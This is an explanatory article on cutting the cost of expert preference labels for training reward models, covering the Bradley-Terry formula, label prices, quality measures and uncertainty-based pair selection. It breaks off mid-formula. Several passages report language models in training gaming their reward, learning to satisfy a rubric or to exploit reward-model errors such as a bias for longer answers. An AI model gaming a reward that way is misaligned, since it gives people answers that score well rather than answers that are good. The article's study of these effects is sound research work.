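# Cutting the cost of expert preference labels for reward models: labelling uncertain pairs, or using a crowd with expert spot checks

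## How preference labels train a reward model, and two ways to buy fewer from experts

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward, that estimates how good people would judge the answer to be. Developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) use it in place of human judges during training, because a language model in training produces far more answers than people could read. The reward model learns from preference pairs, each made up of one prompt and two answers. A judge labels each pair by picking the better answer.

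Most readers can pick the better of two birthday poems, but picking the better of two answers about a drug interaction takes medical knowledge, and people who have it charge more for their time. Developers can buy less of that time in two ways. They can use the reward model's scores to choose which pairs experts label, skipping those whose outcome looks obvious. Or they can pay a crowd of less qualified workers to label everything and have experts check a sample.

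### From a prompt to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgements of language models. The prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the judge preferred that answer. The label records only this choice, not the reason for it or how much better the second answer was.

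Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many such choices to improve a language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) established the procedure that later work followed, which OpenAI used to train a model called InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through a screening test. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to imitate those answers. The contractors then compared models' answers to some 33,000 prompts, ranking four to nine answers at once to save time. The team trained a reward model on the pairs in these rankings, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

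The last step used no human labellers. The language model answered a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Faults in the labels affect the reward model and, through it, the language model. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores too highly by mistake. As Liu and colleagues point out, a reward model can therefore be accurate on average over its training pairs and still train the language model to give bad answers. Developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, which limits the damage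 but does not correct the labels. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, but they need the same labels.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A reward model has to produce a score for each answer, but its training data contain only choices between answers. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the margin, the difference between the two rewards:

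$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. The margin is 1, so the model predicts that a judge will choose A with probability $\sigma(1) = 1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73% of the time. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, so a reward is meaningful only relative to another. Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

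Training adjusts the reward model to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

and the training algorithm minimises its average over all pairs. The table shows what one label contributes when the reward model already favours A by a given margin.

| Margin of A over B | Predicted chance that the judge picks A | Loss if the judge picks A | Loss if the judge picks B |
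|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

The size of a label's push on the margin equals the probability the reward model gave to the opposite choice. At a margin of 4 in favour of A, a label for A has a push of only 0.02. An expert who confirms a confident prediction therefore changes the model very little, which is the reason for skipping obvious pairs. A label for B on the same pair has a push of 0.98. That label is very valuable if the reward model was wrong, but if the judge clicked the wrong button, it does more harm than the same mistake on a close pair.

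Under the formula, mistakes are likely only on close pairs, but real judges also make them on easy ones. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time. This reduces the size of the gradient from the mistaken label at a margin of 4 from 0.98 to about 0.24. It also reduces the gradient from correct labels that contradict the reward model's prediction.

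The plain formula also treats all judges alike. A common extension, described by Liu and colleagues, multiplies the margin by a reliability number for each judge. At a margin of 1, a judge with a reliability of 2 picks the better answer 88% of the time, and one with a reliability of 0.5 only 62%. Liu and colleagues also note that a single number per judge is too crude when someone is dependable on one kind of prompt and poor on another. This is usually the case with specialist subjects.

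### Why some pairs need an expert

Developers may not need a judge when a program can check the answer, such as the final result of a mathematics problem or whether a piece of code passes its tests. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, and it has been very effective in both mathematics and coding. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), it fails for the great majority of real tasks because no program can verify the answer.

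Code itself is only partly checkable. When OpenAI reviewed coding benchmarks, it found that tests taken from open-source projects can reject correct solutions, because developers wrote them to validate one specific change. Tests also miss much of what makes code good. When Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected over 40,000 preference pairs for the chip company NVIDIA in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, they told annotators of code to consider whether it had enough comments and followed established style. They required software engineering experience for the code pairs and a relevant degree for the science and technology pairs. Three to five annotators labelled each pair, so the finished dataset's 13,775 pairs in those two groups took at least 41,000 judgements by qualified people.

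In law, two sound answers may share little wording. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law examinations, therefore rules out grading by textual similarity to a reference solution and uses a panel of language models as graders. Such graders have a mixed record. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded machine-written scripts for the entrance examination for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal. Although it was given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, it scored the scripts higher than the examining committee did and missed many of the legal weaknesses the committee found. GPT-4o is an old model, and *GPBam* cites evidence that three models' pooled marks are closer to experts' marks than the best single model's are. But the graders in *GPBam* also compare each script with a reference solution, and there is none for a new question from a user.

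Medicine has the same gap. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) observe in *ConRub-Med* that answers to open medical questions may be partly right, incomplete, or wrong in a way that matters clinically. No cheap check can tell these cases apart. One substitute is a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt that a language model uses to grade answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a limit of this method: the language model being trained learns to score well on the rubric, which only approximates what a good answer is.

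Laypeople are a poor substitute here because they reward the wrong things. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. Doctors' labels also vary with their level of training. In a blind test in *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), eye doctors compared answers from AMIE, a medical AI system, with answers from the doctors who had written the cases. Consultants preferred the AI answer in 36% of comparisons, fellows in 55% and residents, the most junior group, in 67%. A reward model trained on residents' labels would therefore learn a different preference from one trained on consultants' labels, though these figures do not show which group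 judged better.

Research judgement may be the hardest case, because a proposal's outcome is years away. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers compare research proposals and kept 92 pairs on which the preference was strong. The best language model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The paper puts the figure for human researchers at 77%. With so few pairs, the model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, but machine labels of this quality would be close to useless as a replacement for the researchers' own.

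An expert's choice can still miss what matters most. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 choices by more than 700 clinicians, who also scored the answers for harmlessness and accuracy. The model that clinicians preferred most had the highest share of failing scores for harmlessness, 18%, although the models did not all face the same cases, so this is not a fair ranking of their safety. More troubling, in the analysis of individual choices, length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the clinicians' preferences than their own safety scores did. A preference label records only which answer the expert prefers, so a developer who wants safety has to ask about it separately.

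### Selecting by uncertainty and skipping the rest

The first way to save expert labels starts from the question of which pairs deserve an expert. It usually runs as a loop:

1. Experts label a small random set of pairs, and the developer trains a first reward model on them.
2. The reward model scores both answers of every pair in a large unlabelled pool.
3. A selection rule, meaning a formula that ranks pairs by how useful a label would be, puts the pairs with the most uncertain outcome at the top.
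4. Experts label the top of the list. The developer leaves out the rest or gives them machine labels, which means treating the answer with the higher reward as the better one.
5. The developer retrains the reward model on the enlarged data and returns to the second step, until the budget runs out or accuracy on a separate set of expert labels stops rising.

The idea of labelling uncertain pairs is as old as the modern form of the training method. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from human comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. They fitted three reward models, each on a different random resample of the labels, and treated disagreement among the three as a sign that they had too little data to judge a pair. They drew about ten candidate pairs for every one they showed to a person, and chose those on which the three models' predictions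 varied most.

They called the rule "a crude approximation" and reported that in some tasks it performed worse than choosing pairs at random. In that comparison, a program supplied error-free labels from the game's or simulator's true reward, so human carelessness cannot explain the result. Their human labels were also cheap, because a contractor with no special training needed only three to five seconds for each. For language models, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) reports no gain over random choice from using the same kind of disagreement. Researchers have kept working on the approach, and *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) lists work from 2024 and 2026 that uses several reward models to select pairs for labelling.

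Whatever rule selects the uncertain pairs, experts can miss the pairs that the reward model gets wrong with high confidence. Suppose the early labels happened to favour long answers, and the reward model now scores a long, wrong answer far above a short, correct one. The large margin makes the pair look certain, so it isn't sent to an expert. If the developer gives it a machine label, the wrong preference is added to the training data as if it were correct.

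### Crowd labels with expert spot checks

The second way leaves the choice of pairs alone and turns on how far a developer can trust cheap labels:

1. Crowd workers label every pair, several workers to a pair.
2. The developer mixes golden questions, pairs with a known answer, into each worker's tasks and removes workers who get too many of them wrong.
3. A vote, sometimes with more weight for the more reliable workers, turns the remaining choices into one crowd label per pair.
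4. Experts relabel a random sample without seeing the crowd's choice. The share of the sample on which the two differ is the estimated label error rate.
5. The developer accepts the crowd labels where that rate is low enough, and sends the subjects or batches where it is too high to experts.

Because the sample is random, it can catch confident mistakes that uncertainty-based selection misses, as well as errors that many workers share. In the data behind *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts and crowd workers read the same conversations. In 48% of the conversations where experts found a reply dismissive, at least one crowd worker found it validating or understanding, while no two experts ever disagreed in this way.

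However, a spot check only estimates how often the crowd is wrong, and most of the errors remain unfound. If experts relabel 100 of 1,000 pairs and disagree with the crowd on 15, the developer can correct those 15 and should expect about 135 more errors among the other 900.

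## What an expert label costs and how its quality is measured

How much either method can save depends first on what experts charge. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys to help train AI systems, $170 for condensed matter physics specialists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) offered its expert annotators a similar rate, $250 an hour.

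Many specialists earn much less. In January 2026, job postings from Mercor, which recruits professionals for AI developers, offered from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts (Fortune, 2026). Mercor's website claimed an average of $86. The company pays around 30,000 people by the hour, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). For ordinary data labelling, Anthropic told AFP that it requires pay of at least $16 an hour. Most of these are advertised or claimed rates, and they exclude any fee the recruiter charges the developer.

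### What lawyers' time buys

Calculating the price of a label from an hourly rate requires knowing how long the label takes. In *JUDGMENTBENCH* (2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues timed 51 practising lawyers as they chose between two answers and as they scored single answers against rubrics written by other legal experts. The 30 tasks came from a collection built by the legal AI company Harvey. One task is to provide counter-arguments to a summary judgment brief, and another is to identify the clauses in a services agreement that a change of control would trigger.

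To compare rubric scoring with pairwise preferences, the researchers needed to know which answers were better without relying on either method. They therefore had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, write answers to each task at three levels, with instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work on six dimensions, including precision, completeness and analytical depth. Each lawyer alternated between methods, scoring three answers on one task (one from each level) and comparing three answers two at a time on the next. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences in about 242 hours.

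The cost of $48,500, or about $16 a judgement, is an estimate of what the lawyers' time was worth. Eleven of them worked at large firms and gave their time for free, which Yang and colleagues valued at $1,000 an hour. The other 40 came through the data company Snorkel AI, and their time was valued at $125 an hour. At these rates, the large-firm lawyers would have supplied about 21 of the 242 hours but 43% of the value.

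The $16 also averages over two tasks of different lengths. The median preference took 1.92 minutes and the median rubric score took 4.73. At those speeds, a lawyer charging $125 an hour costs $4 per preference and about $10 per rubric score, and one charging $1,000 an hour costs $32 and about $79. A preference between two answers the lawyer hadn't already read would probably cost more, because each answer here appeared in two of a lawyer's three comparisons and needed a full reading only once.

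Preferences were more accurate than rubric scores, as well as faster. Lawyers chose the higher-level answer in 66.9% of comparisons, while rubric scores put it ahead in 54.2%, counting ties as half; guessing would give 50%. The rubrics did worse partly because both answers got the same mark in about three quarters of the comparisons on single criteria.

The difference was larger when the researchers pooled all the lawyers' judgements on a task. Ranking the three levels by pooled preferences gave an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.150 for rubric scores. A single preference is thus a weak signal, even from an experienced lawyer, but many preferences together recover the order well.

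Length complicates this result because the higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. A lawyer who always chose the longer answer would have scored almost perfectly. Yang and colleagues therefore regenerated the weaker answer in 300 pairs to make it longer than the excellent one, then asked 12 of the lawyers to judge the pairs again. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

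If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, about 66% of the original advantage over guessing is associated with length. The excellent answer would then win about 57% of comparisons between answers of equal length, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics, which the researchers did not retest for the effect of length. The lawyers may have been right to prefer longer answers, since a longer legal analysis may cover more of the problem, and the rewriting may have improved the weaker answers. But a reward model trained on these preferences would probably learn to reward length, whether or not the extra words were useful.

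For a developer who only needs to know which answer is better, collecting preferences still looks like the better use of a lawyer's time. At the median speeds, ordering three answers takes about six minutes by comparison and 14 by rubric. The rubric also records which criteria an answer failed, which helps if someone later has to audit the labels. The study did not train a reward model on either kind of judgement, so it does not show which kind would produce the better model for the same money.

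### The effective price of a label

Two studies from 2026 give itemised costs for ordinary labels. In both, people sorted text into categories, and each item had a correct answer. This is usually easier than preference labelling that involves deciding which of two long answers is better.

In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers label German restaurant reviews. In the easier of two tasks, workers marked which aspects of the restaurant a sentence judged, such as food or service, and whether the judgement was positive. In the harder one, they also marked the words that named the aspect. The workers earned £9 an hour. Three of them labelled each sentence, which cost about £0.41 in total including platform fees, or roughly £0.14 per worker.

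In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked people to decide whether "they" in a Reddit comment meant a group, a person in general or one specific person. Labels from crowd workers on the platform Prolific cost $40.98 per 100. Labels from seven local students, whom Hartmann recruited for their good results in linguistics classes, cost $68.75 per 100. The students got 80.8% of their labels right. Crowd workers who listed skills in English language got 68.5% right, and those who did not got 69.0%, so listing the skill made no difference. A developer who buys "expert" labels through a platform should therefore test the workers instead of relying on the skills they list.

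After discarding 23 of the 41 crowd workers who claimed the skill, Hartmann put the price of 100 usable crowd labels at $93.33. The calculation generalises to any labelling project:

$$\text{effective price} = \frac{\text{price of one judgement} \times \text{judgements per item}}{\text{share of items kept}}$$

An item is anything that gets a label, such as a sentence or a preference pair. The table applies the formula to both studies and to an invented example in which three lawyers at $400 an hour each spend two minutes on a preference pair. The example assumes that the developer keeps 60% of the pairs, because Yasunaga and colleagues removed 40% of their knowledge and mathematics samples when experts found faulty reasoning in answers that reached the correct result.

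| Labels | One judgement | Judgements per item | Share kept | Effective price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, restaurant reviews | £0.14 | 3 | 100% | £0.41 |
| Crowd, pronouns | $0.41 | 1 | 44% | $0.93 |
| Students, pronouns | $0.69 | 1 | 100% | $0.69 |
| Lawyers, preference pairs (invented) | $13.33 | 3 | 60% | $66.67 |

Each pair the lawyers do not label therefore saves about $67, five times the price of one judgement. Crowd workers paid $16 an hour would cost $2.67 a pair if they took equally long and went through the same checks.

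The share of people kept depends on how strict the developer is. Hartmann first removed people who did worse than chance on a few questions that required looking up the context, then kept only the more accurate half of the rest. The second step discards half of any group, however careful. The same filter kept only two of the seven students, but the $68.75 price is based on the labels of all seven. If the students had to pass the filter too, 100 usable labels from them would cost about $240. The study is therefore poor evidence that recruited students are cheaper than a crowd. Seven students are also too few to show whether students label more accurately, and their lead over the crowd was not statistically significant.

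Dividing the price by accuracy gives yet another ranking. Without any filter, 100 correct labels cost $59.82 from the crowd and $85.13 from the students. But a developer cannot tell which labels are correct, so would also have to accept about 46 wrong ones from the crowd or about 24 from the students. Whether the crowd is better value depends on how much the additional errors harm training, which the price per correct label does not measure.

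Machine labels have changed this comparison too. In the pronoun study, the best language model, Kimi K3, labelled 94.5% of the comments correctly, while a majority vote of 48 people labelled 86.2% correctly. Donhauser and colleagues estimate that labelling a restaurant review with a model on one's own hardware costs at most a quarter of a US cent. A crowd is no longer the obvious cheap option for tasks with clear definitions and a correct answer. The case for paying people is stronger where machine labels are weak, as they were for the research proposals in *TASTE*.

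### Three measures of quality

Papers on labelling report at least three different figures as evidence of quality, and it is easy to mistake one for another:

- Agreement between judges is the share of cases in which two judges of the same pair choose the same answer. Nobody needs to know the correct label to calculate it. Two judges who guess will agree half the time, so some papers report kappa, which rescales agreement so that guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1.
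- Agreement with a reference label is the share of labels that match the one treated as correct. It equals 100% minus the label error rate.
- Accuracy of the trained reward model is the share of new pairs, kept out of the training data, on which the model gives the higher reward to the answer that experts prefer.

In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, the lawyers' preferences matched the intended quality level, which served as the reference, in 66.9% of cases, and matched the majority choice of the other lawyers in 66.2%. The two figures are close but measure different things. If all the lawyers had shared a habit unrelated to quality, the second could have been 100% while the first was 50%.

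An invented example shows how the measures can differ. Suppose experts prefer the longer answer in 70% of a large set of medical pairs and the shorter one in the rest. A developer can hire one of three crowds. Workers in the first two understand the questions but make random mistakes, on 25% of pairs in the first crowd and 35% in the second. Workers in the third always choose the longer answer.

| Crowd | Agreement between judges | Agreement with experts' labels | Reward model's accuracy, given enough pairs |
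|---|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes on 25% of pairs | 62.5% | 75% | Can rise well above 75% |
| Random mistakes on 35% of pairs | 54.5% | 65% | Can rise well above 65%, but needs more pairs |
| Always chooses the longer answer | 100% | 70% | About 70% |

Two workers from the first crowd are both right on 56.25% of pairs (0.75 × 0.75) and both wrong on 6.25%, so they agree on 62.5%. Their mistakes follow no pattern, so they still choose the better answer more often than the worse one, and a reward model with enough examples can learn what makes an answer better. The third crowd's labels teach the reward model a simple rule that is wrong on 30% of pairs, and more labels from the same workers would only reinforce that rule.

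If a developer replaced the first crowd with the third, agreement between judges would rise from 62.5% to 100%, but agreement with the experts would fall from 75% to 70%. Replacing the second crowd with the third would raise both figures and still produce a worse reward model. The effect of wrong labels on training depends both on how many there are and on whether the errors follow a pattern that the model can learn.

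For the restaurant reviews, agreement was high but the training data was no better. Donhauser and colleagues obtained four sets of labels for the same 1,000 sentences from the crowd, students, the language model Gemma 3, and a doctoral student with experience of the task, who revised existing labels. They trained several models on each set and tested them on 924 other sentences that two experts had labelled. The table gives the results for one of these models, Llama 3.1 8B. All figures are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a labeller misses something or marks something that is not there.

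| Source of labels | Easier task: agreement | Easier task: trained model | Harder task: agreement | Harder task: trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 79.0 | 85.6 | 32.4 | 65.5 |
| Students | 63.4 | 85.7 | 50.5 | 69.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 97.2 | 84.9 | 90.2 | 66.2 |
| Expert | (one person) | 86.4 | (one person) | 71.5 |

Gemma's labels had by far the highest agreement on both tasks, but on the harder one, the model trained on them was worse than the model trained on the students' labels. Gemma's agreement is high because it is measured between five runs of the same language model, which tend to repeat the same mistakes. The students' agreement on the easier task was low partly because two of them misread the instructions and chose "neutral" for every aspect that a sentence did not mention. The final labels came from a vote of three students, so the others could outvote such mistakes, which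 may be why the mistakes hardly affected the trained model.

This result did not hold for the other models in the study. On the harder task, all three scored higher with Gemma's labels than with the students', though the difference was only 0.04 points for one, and another was Gemma itself, which had an advantage with its own labels. On the easier task, the trained models' scores differ by less than two points, too little to rank the label sources. High agreement is weak evidence that labels are right, though low agreement is still a reason to look for a problem, such as unclear instructions.

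The trained reward model's accuracy comes closest to what a developer wants to know, provided that experts label the test pairs. In the invented example, the reward model would score close to 100% if the crowd that always chooses the longer answer also labelled the test pairs. A developer who saves on training labels still has to buy expert labels for testing. At the lawyers' effective price of $67 a pair, a test set of 400 pairs would cost about $27,000.

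## How a reward model's uncertainty picks the pairs to label

When expert labels cost $67 a pair, as in the example of the three lawyers, a developer wants to buy them only where they will change the reward model. A prediction near 50% is not enough to identify those pairs, because it can come from either model uncertainty or ambiguity. Model uncertainty, which research papers call epistemic uncertainty, comes from too little data, and more labels would remove it. Ambiguity, or aleatoric uncertainty, remains however many labels the developer buys, because the answers are equally good or experts judge them differently.

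### Two pairs with the same prediction

A single reward model cannot separate the two causes because it gives only one margin per pair. Developers therefore often train an ensemble, a group of reward models like the three that Christiano and colleagues used. Suppose an ensemble of ten models scores two pairs. The first pair is two condolence letters, and every model gives letter A a 50% chance of being preferred. The second is two answers about a drug interaction, and five models give answer A a 90% chance while the other five give it 10%.

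| | Condolence letters | Drug interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 50% | 50% |
| Average margin | 0 | 0 |
| Variance of the predictions | 0 | 0.16 |
| Average doubt within each model | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Expected information from a label | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |

The variance is the average squared distance from the average prediction. For the drug pair, every prediction is 0.4 away from the average of 0.5, so the variance is 0.4², or 0.16.

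The last two rows use entropy, which measures doubt about a choice in bits. If A has a chance $p$, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This equals 1 bit at 50% and 0.47 bits at 90% or 10%. The expected information from a label is the doubt in the average prediction minus the average doubt within each model:

$$\text{expected information} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

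Here $K$ is the number of models, $p_k$ is the prediction of model $k$ and $\bar p$ is the average prediction. Both pairs have 1 bit of uncertainty. All of it is ambiguity for the letters, but 0.53 bits for the drug pair come from disagreement between the models, which a label can reduce.

Suppose an expert now picks A in both pairs. For the drug pair, half the models gave this outcome nine times the probability that the other half did. Bayes' rule therefore raises the combined weight of the models that favoured A from 50% to 90%, and the average prediction rises from 50% to 82%. For the letters, every model gave the outcome the same probability, so the label changes neither the models' weights nor the 50% prediction. Both pairs had a margin of zero before the expert labelled them, so a developer who ranks pairs by margin alone cannot tell which one to send to the expert.

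### Estimating model uncertainty

The example assumes that the models disagree where they lack data. But ten models can also all predict 50% because none has learned anything relevant, so a pair that is only unfamiliar looks ambiguous. Much of the research on estimating uncertainty tries to prevent this without using too much compute.

Training ten separate language models takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually share one. They freeze it, so training no longer changes it, and use it to turn each prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. They then train several small networks, called heads, each of which turns the embedding into a reward. The spread of these rewards measures model uncertainty. This design is a simple kind of epistemic neural network, which represents a range of plausible reward functions instead of one. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026)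 uses such a network to choose pairs.

*RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares four designs. Its ensemble has 20 heads, and the training loss includes two extra terms that keep the spread of their rewards meaningful. One keeps each head close to its own random starting point, so the heads still disagree where the labels give no guidance. The other pulls all rewards towards zero. Without it, one head could add 100 to every reward, which would increase the spread without changing any prediction.

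When choosing pairs to label, the spread of the margin matters more than the spread of each reward. Suppose three heads give answer A rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and give answer B rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Both rewards are uncertain, but every head scores A higher than B by 1. The ETH researchers calculate a separate range for each answer and call a prediction confident only if the two ranges do not overlap, so they would class this pair as uncertain. A developer who used their method could pay for unnecessary labels.

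The other three designs are:

- Adapter ensembles add a small set of trainable weights to every layer of the language model, with a separate set for each of eight members. The embeddings can then adapt to the preference data, but training costs more.
- Dropout uses one network and runs it 20 times, switching off a different random part of the embedding each time. This avoids training several models. However, Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, cite evidence that dropout approximates model uncertainty poorly.
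- A Bayesian last layer uses one linear head, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. Instead of a single value for each weight, it keeps a probability distribution over the values that fit the labels.

With a Bayesian last layer, the uncertainty of a margin follows from a formula:

$$u = \sqrt{d^\top H^{-1} d}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_i d_i d_i^\top$$

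Here $d$ is the difference between the embeddings of the two answers in a new pair, $d_i$ is the same difference for labelled pair $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how uncertain the weights are before any labels arrive. If the embedding had one feature, $\lambda$ were 1 and all pairs differed by 1 on that feature, the uncertainty would fall from 1 to 0.30 after ten labels and to 0.10 after 99. The ETH researchers used this version to save computing time. It depends on which pairs experts have labelled but not on which answers they chose.

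Zhou and Biyik propose a way to get many models with less computation. They describe the network's weights with a much smaller set of numbers and update a probability distribution over those numbers after each label. They can then sample as many models as they like without training each one. In simulated control tasks, their method ran faster than four common alternatives and used labels at least as efficiently, but they did not test it on language models.

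In all methods that share a frozen language model, the heads cannot use information that is missing from the embedding. For example, if the embedding does not record whether a dose is correct, the heads may agree on the wrong answer.

### How good the estimates are

The ETH researchers trained their four designs on three public datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark that covers chat, safety and reasoning. They started from either general-purpose Qwen3 models or Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of Qwen3 models already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs.

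The Bayesian last layer had the highest combined score for accuracy and confidence in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on one of the three datasets. The starting model had a larger effect than the design. Designs with frozen embeddings did much better when they started from Skywork than from plain Qwen3, where they fell behind the adapter ensemble and dropout, which also train the underlying language model. A developer who wants to save compute by freezing the embeddings would therefore do better to start from an existing reward model such as Skywork. RewardBench consists largely of general prompts, though, so the benefit could be smaller in law or medicine.

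The researchers also measured calibration, which compares predicted probabilities with how often the predictions come true. When a well-calibrated model favours an answer at 70%, that answer wins about 70% of the time. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was typically below 10 percentage points for all designs. Each design also gives an upper and a lower bound for every prediction, and the actual frequencies typically fell outside these bounds by less than 4 points on average. This second result is weak evidence because the measure penalises only frequencies outside the bounds, so a model that set bounds of 0% and 100% for every pair would get a perfect score.

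Larger language models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. Overconfidence is worse than underconfidence for a developer who skips obvious pairs, because it leads them to skip pairs that only look obvious. *RewardUQ* does not use these estimates to choose which pairs to label, so it doesn't show how many labels a better estimate would save.

### Smallest margin and expected information

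The simplest rule selects the pairs with the smallest $|r_A - r_B|$, where the predicted preference is closest to 50%. It needs only one reward model, but it doesn't distinguish ambiguous pairs from unfamiliar ones, so it would send an expert both the condolence letters and the drug interaction.

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, tested how much this confusion matters. They used a public dataset in which people had compared summaries of Reddit posts, and revealed each label only when their program selected that pair. Using the same method, they compared selecting pairs by the total uncertainty in the average prediction with selecting them by only the part that comes from disagreement between models. With the same number of labels, selecting by disagreement produced models that predicted people's choices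 clearly better. The researchers attribute this to noise in preference labels. Labellers typically agree with each other only 60% to 75% of the time, so many pairs with predictions near 50% are ambiguous.

The rule that ranks pairs by expected information is called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement). It favours pairs for which the models' predictions are confident but conflicting. Ranking by the variance of the predictions, as Christiano and colleagues did, usually leads to similar choices, but not always. The variance is 0.01 both when half the models predict 60% and half 40%, and when half predict 99% and half 79%, but the expected information is 0.03 bits in the first case and 0.09 bits in the second.

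BALD would therefore pick the second pair, even though all the models predict the same answer. About nine tenths of the pair's value comes from the 11% chance that the expert picks the other answer, which would be strong evidence against the models that predicted 99%. A mistaken click would have the same effect, so BALD depends on careful labelling for pairs like this.

### Why uncertainty alone buys duplicates

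BALD scores each pair as if its label were the only one the developer will buy. Suppose the pool contains a second drug-interaction pair on which every model makes the same prediction as on the first. Labelling either pair is expected to provide 0.53 bits of information. Once an expert has labelled one, the average prediction for the other moves to 82% or 18%, and labelling it is expected to provide only 0.21 bits. A developer who buys both labels at once therefore pays full price for the second but can expect less than half as much information from it as from the first.

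Melo and colleagues saw this happen. Their pool had about 92,000 pairs but only about 14,000 different posts, since many posts had several pairs of summaries. They collected labels in batches of 320, and only about 70% of the posts in a typical BALD batch were distinct. Some posts appeared more than ten times in a batch. On the Reddit test data, BALD did no better than choosing pairs at random.

Their own rule, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for prompts unlike those already bought. With the settings they chose, the score of a pair with prompt $x$ is

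$$\text{expected information} + 0.01\,[\log D(x) - \psi(n(x)+1)]$$

$D(x)$ is twice the distance from the prompt's embedding to its 13th nearest neighbour in the dataset, so it is large for unusual prompts. $n(x)$ is the number of prompts within half that distance that the program has already selected. $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. The first selection in a neighbourhood lowers the score of the other prompts there by 0.01, the second by 0.005 and the third by 0.0033. The program updates these counts after every selection, so the bonus prevents duplicates within a batch even though the models' predictions stay fixed until the next round of training.

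For almost the whole run, no prompt appeared twice in a BAL-PM batch. On the Reddit data, BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict equally well. When the researchers tested the same models on summaries of news articles, a kind of text that was not in the training data, the saving was 68%. On Reddit, language models with 70 and 140 billion parameters gave about the same saving as the original 7-billion-parameter model.

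These savings don't count the 33,083 further labelled pairs that the researchers used to choose the settings and decide when to stop training, which is more than the roughly 24,000 labelled in a full run of BAL-PM. A developer who is short of expert labels would have to take the settings from another project and hope that they fit. The researchers also warn that the bonus may favour nonsensical prompts if these are scattered across sparse parts of the embedding space.

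### Fisher information and moderate margins

Variety can also come from the selection rule itself, without a separate bonus. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use the statistics of experimental design, a field that studies which measurements determine unknown quantities most precisely. Here the unknown quantities are the weights in the last layer of the reward model, and the Fisher information measures how much one label helps to determine them:

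$$I = p(1-p)\,d\,d^\top$$

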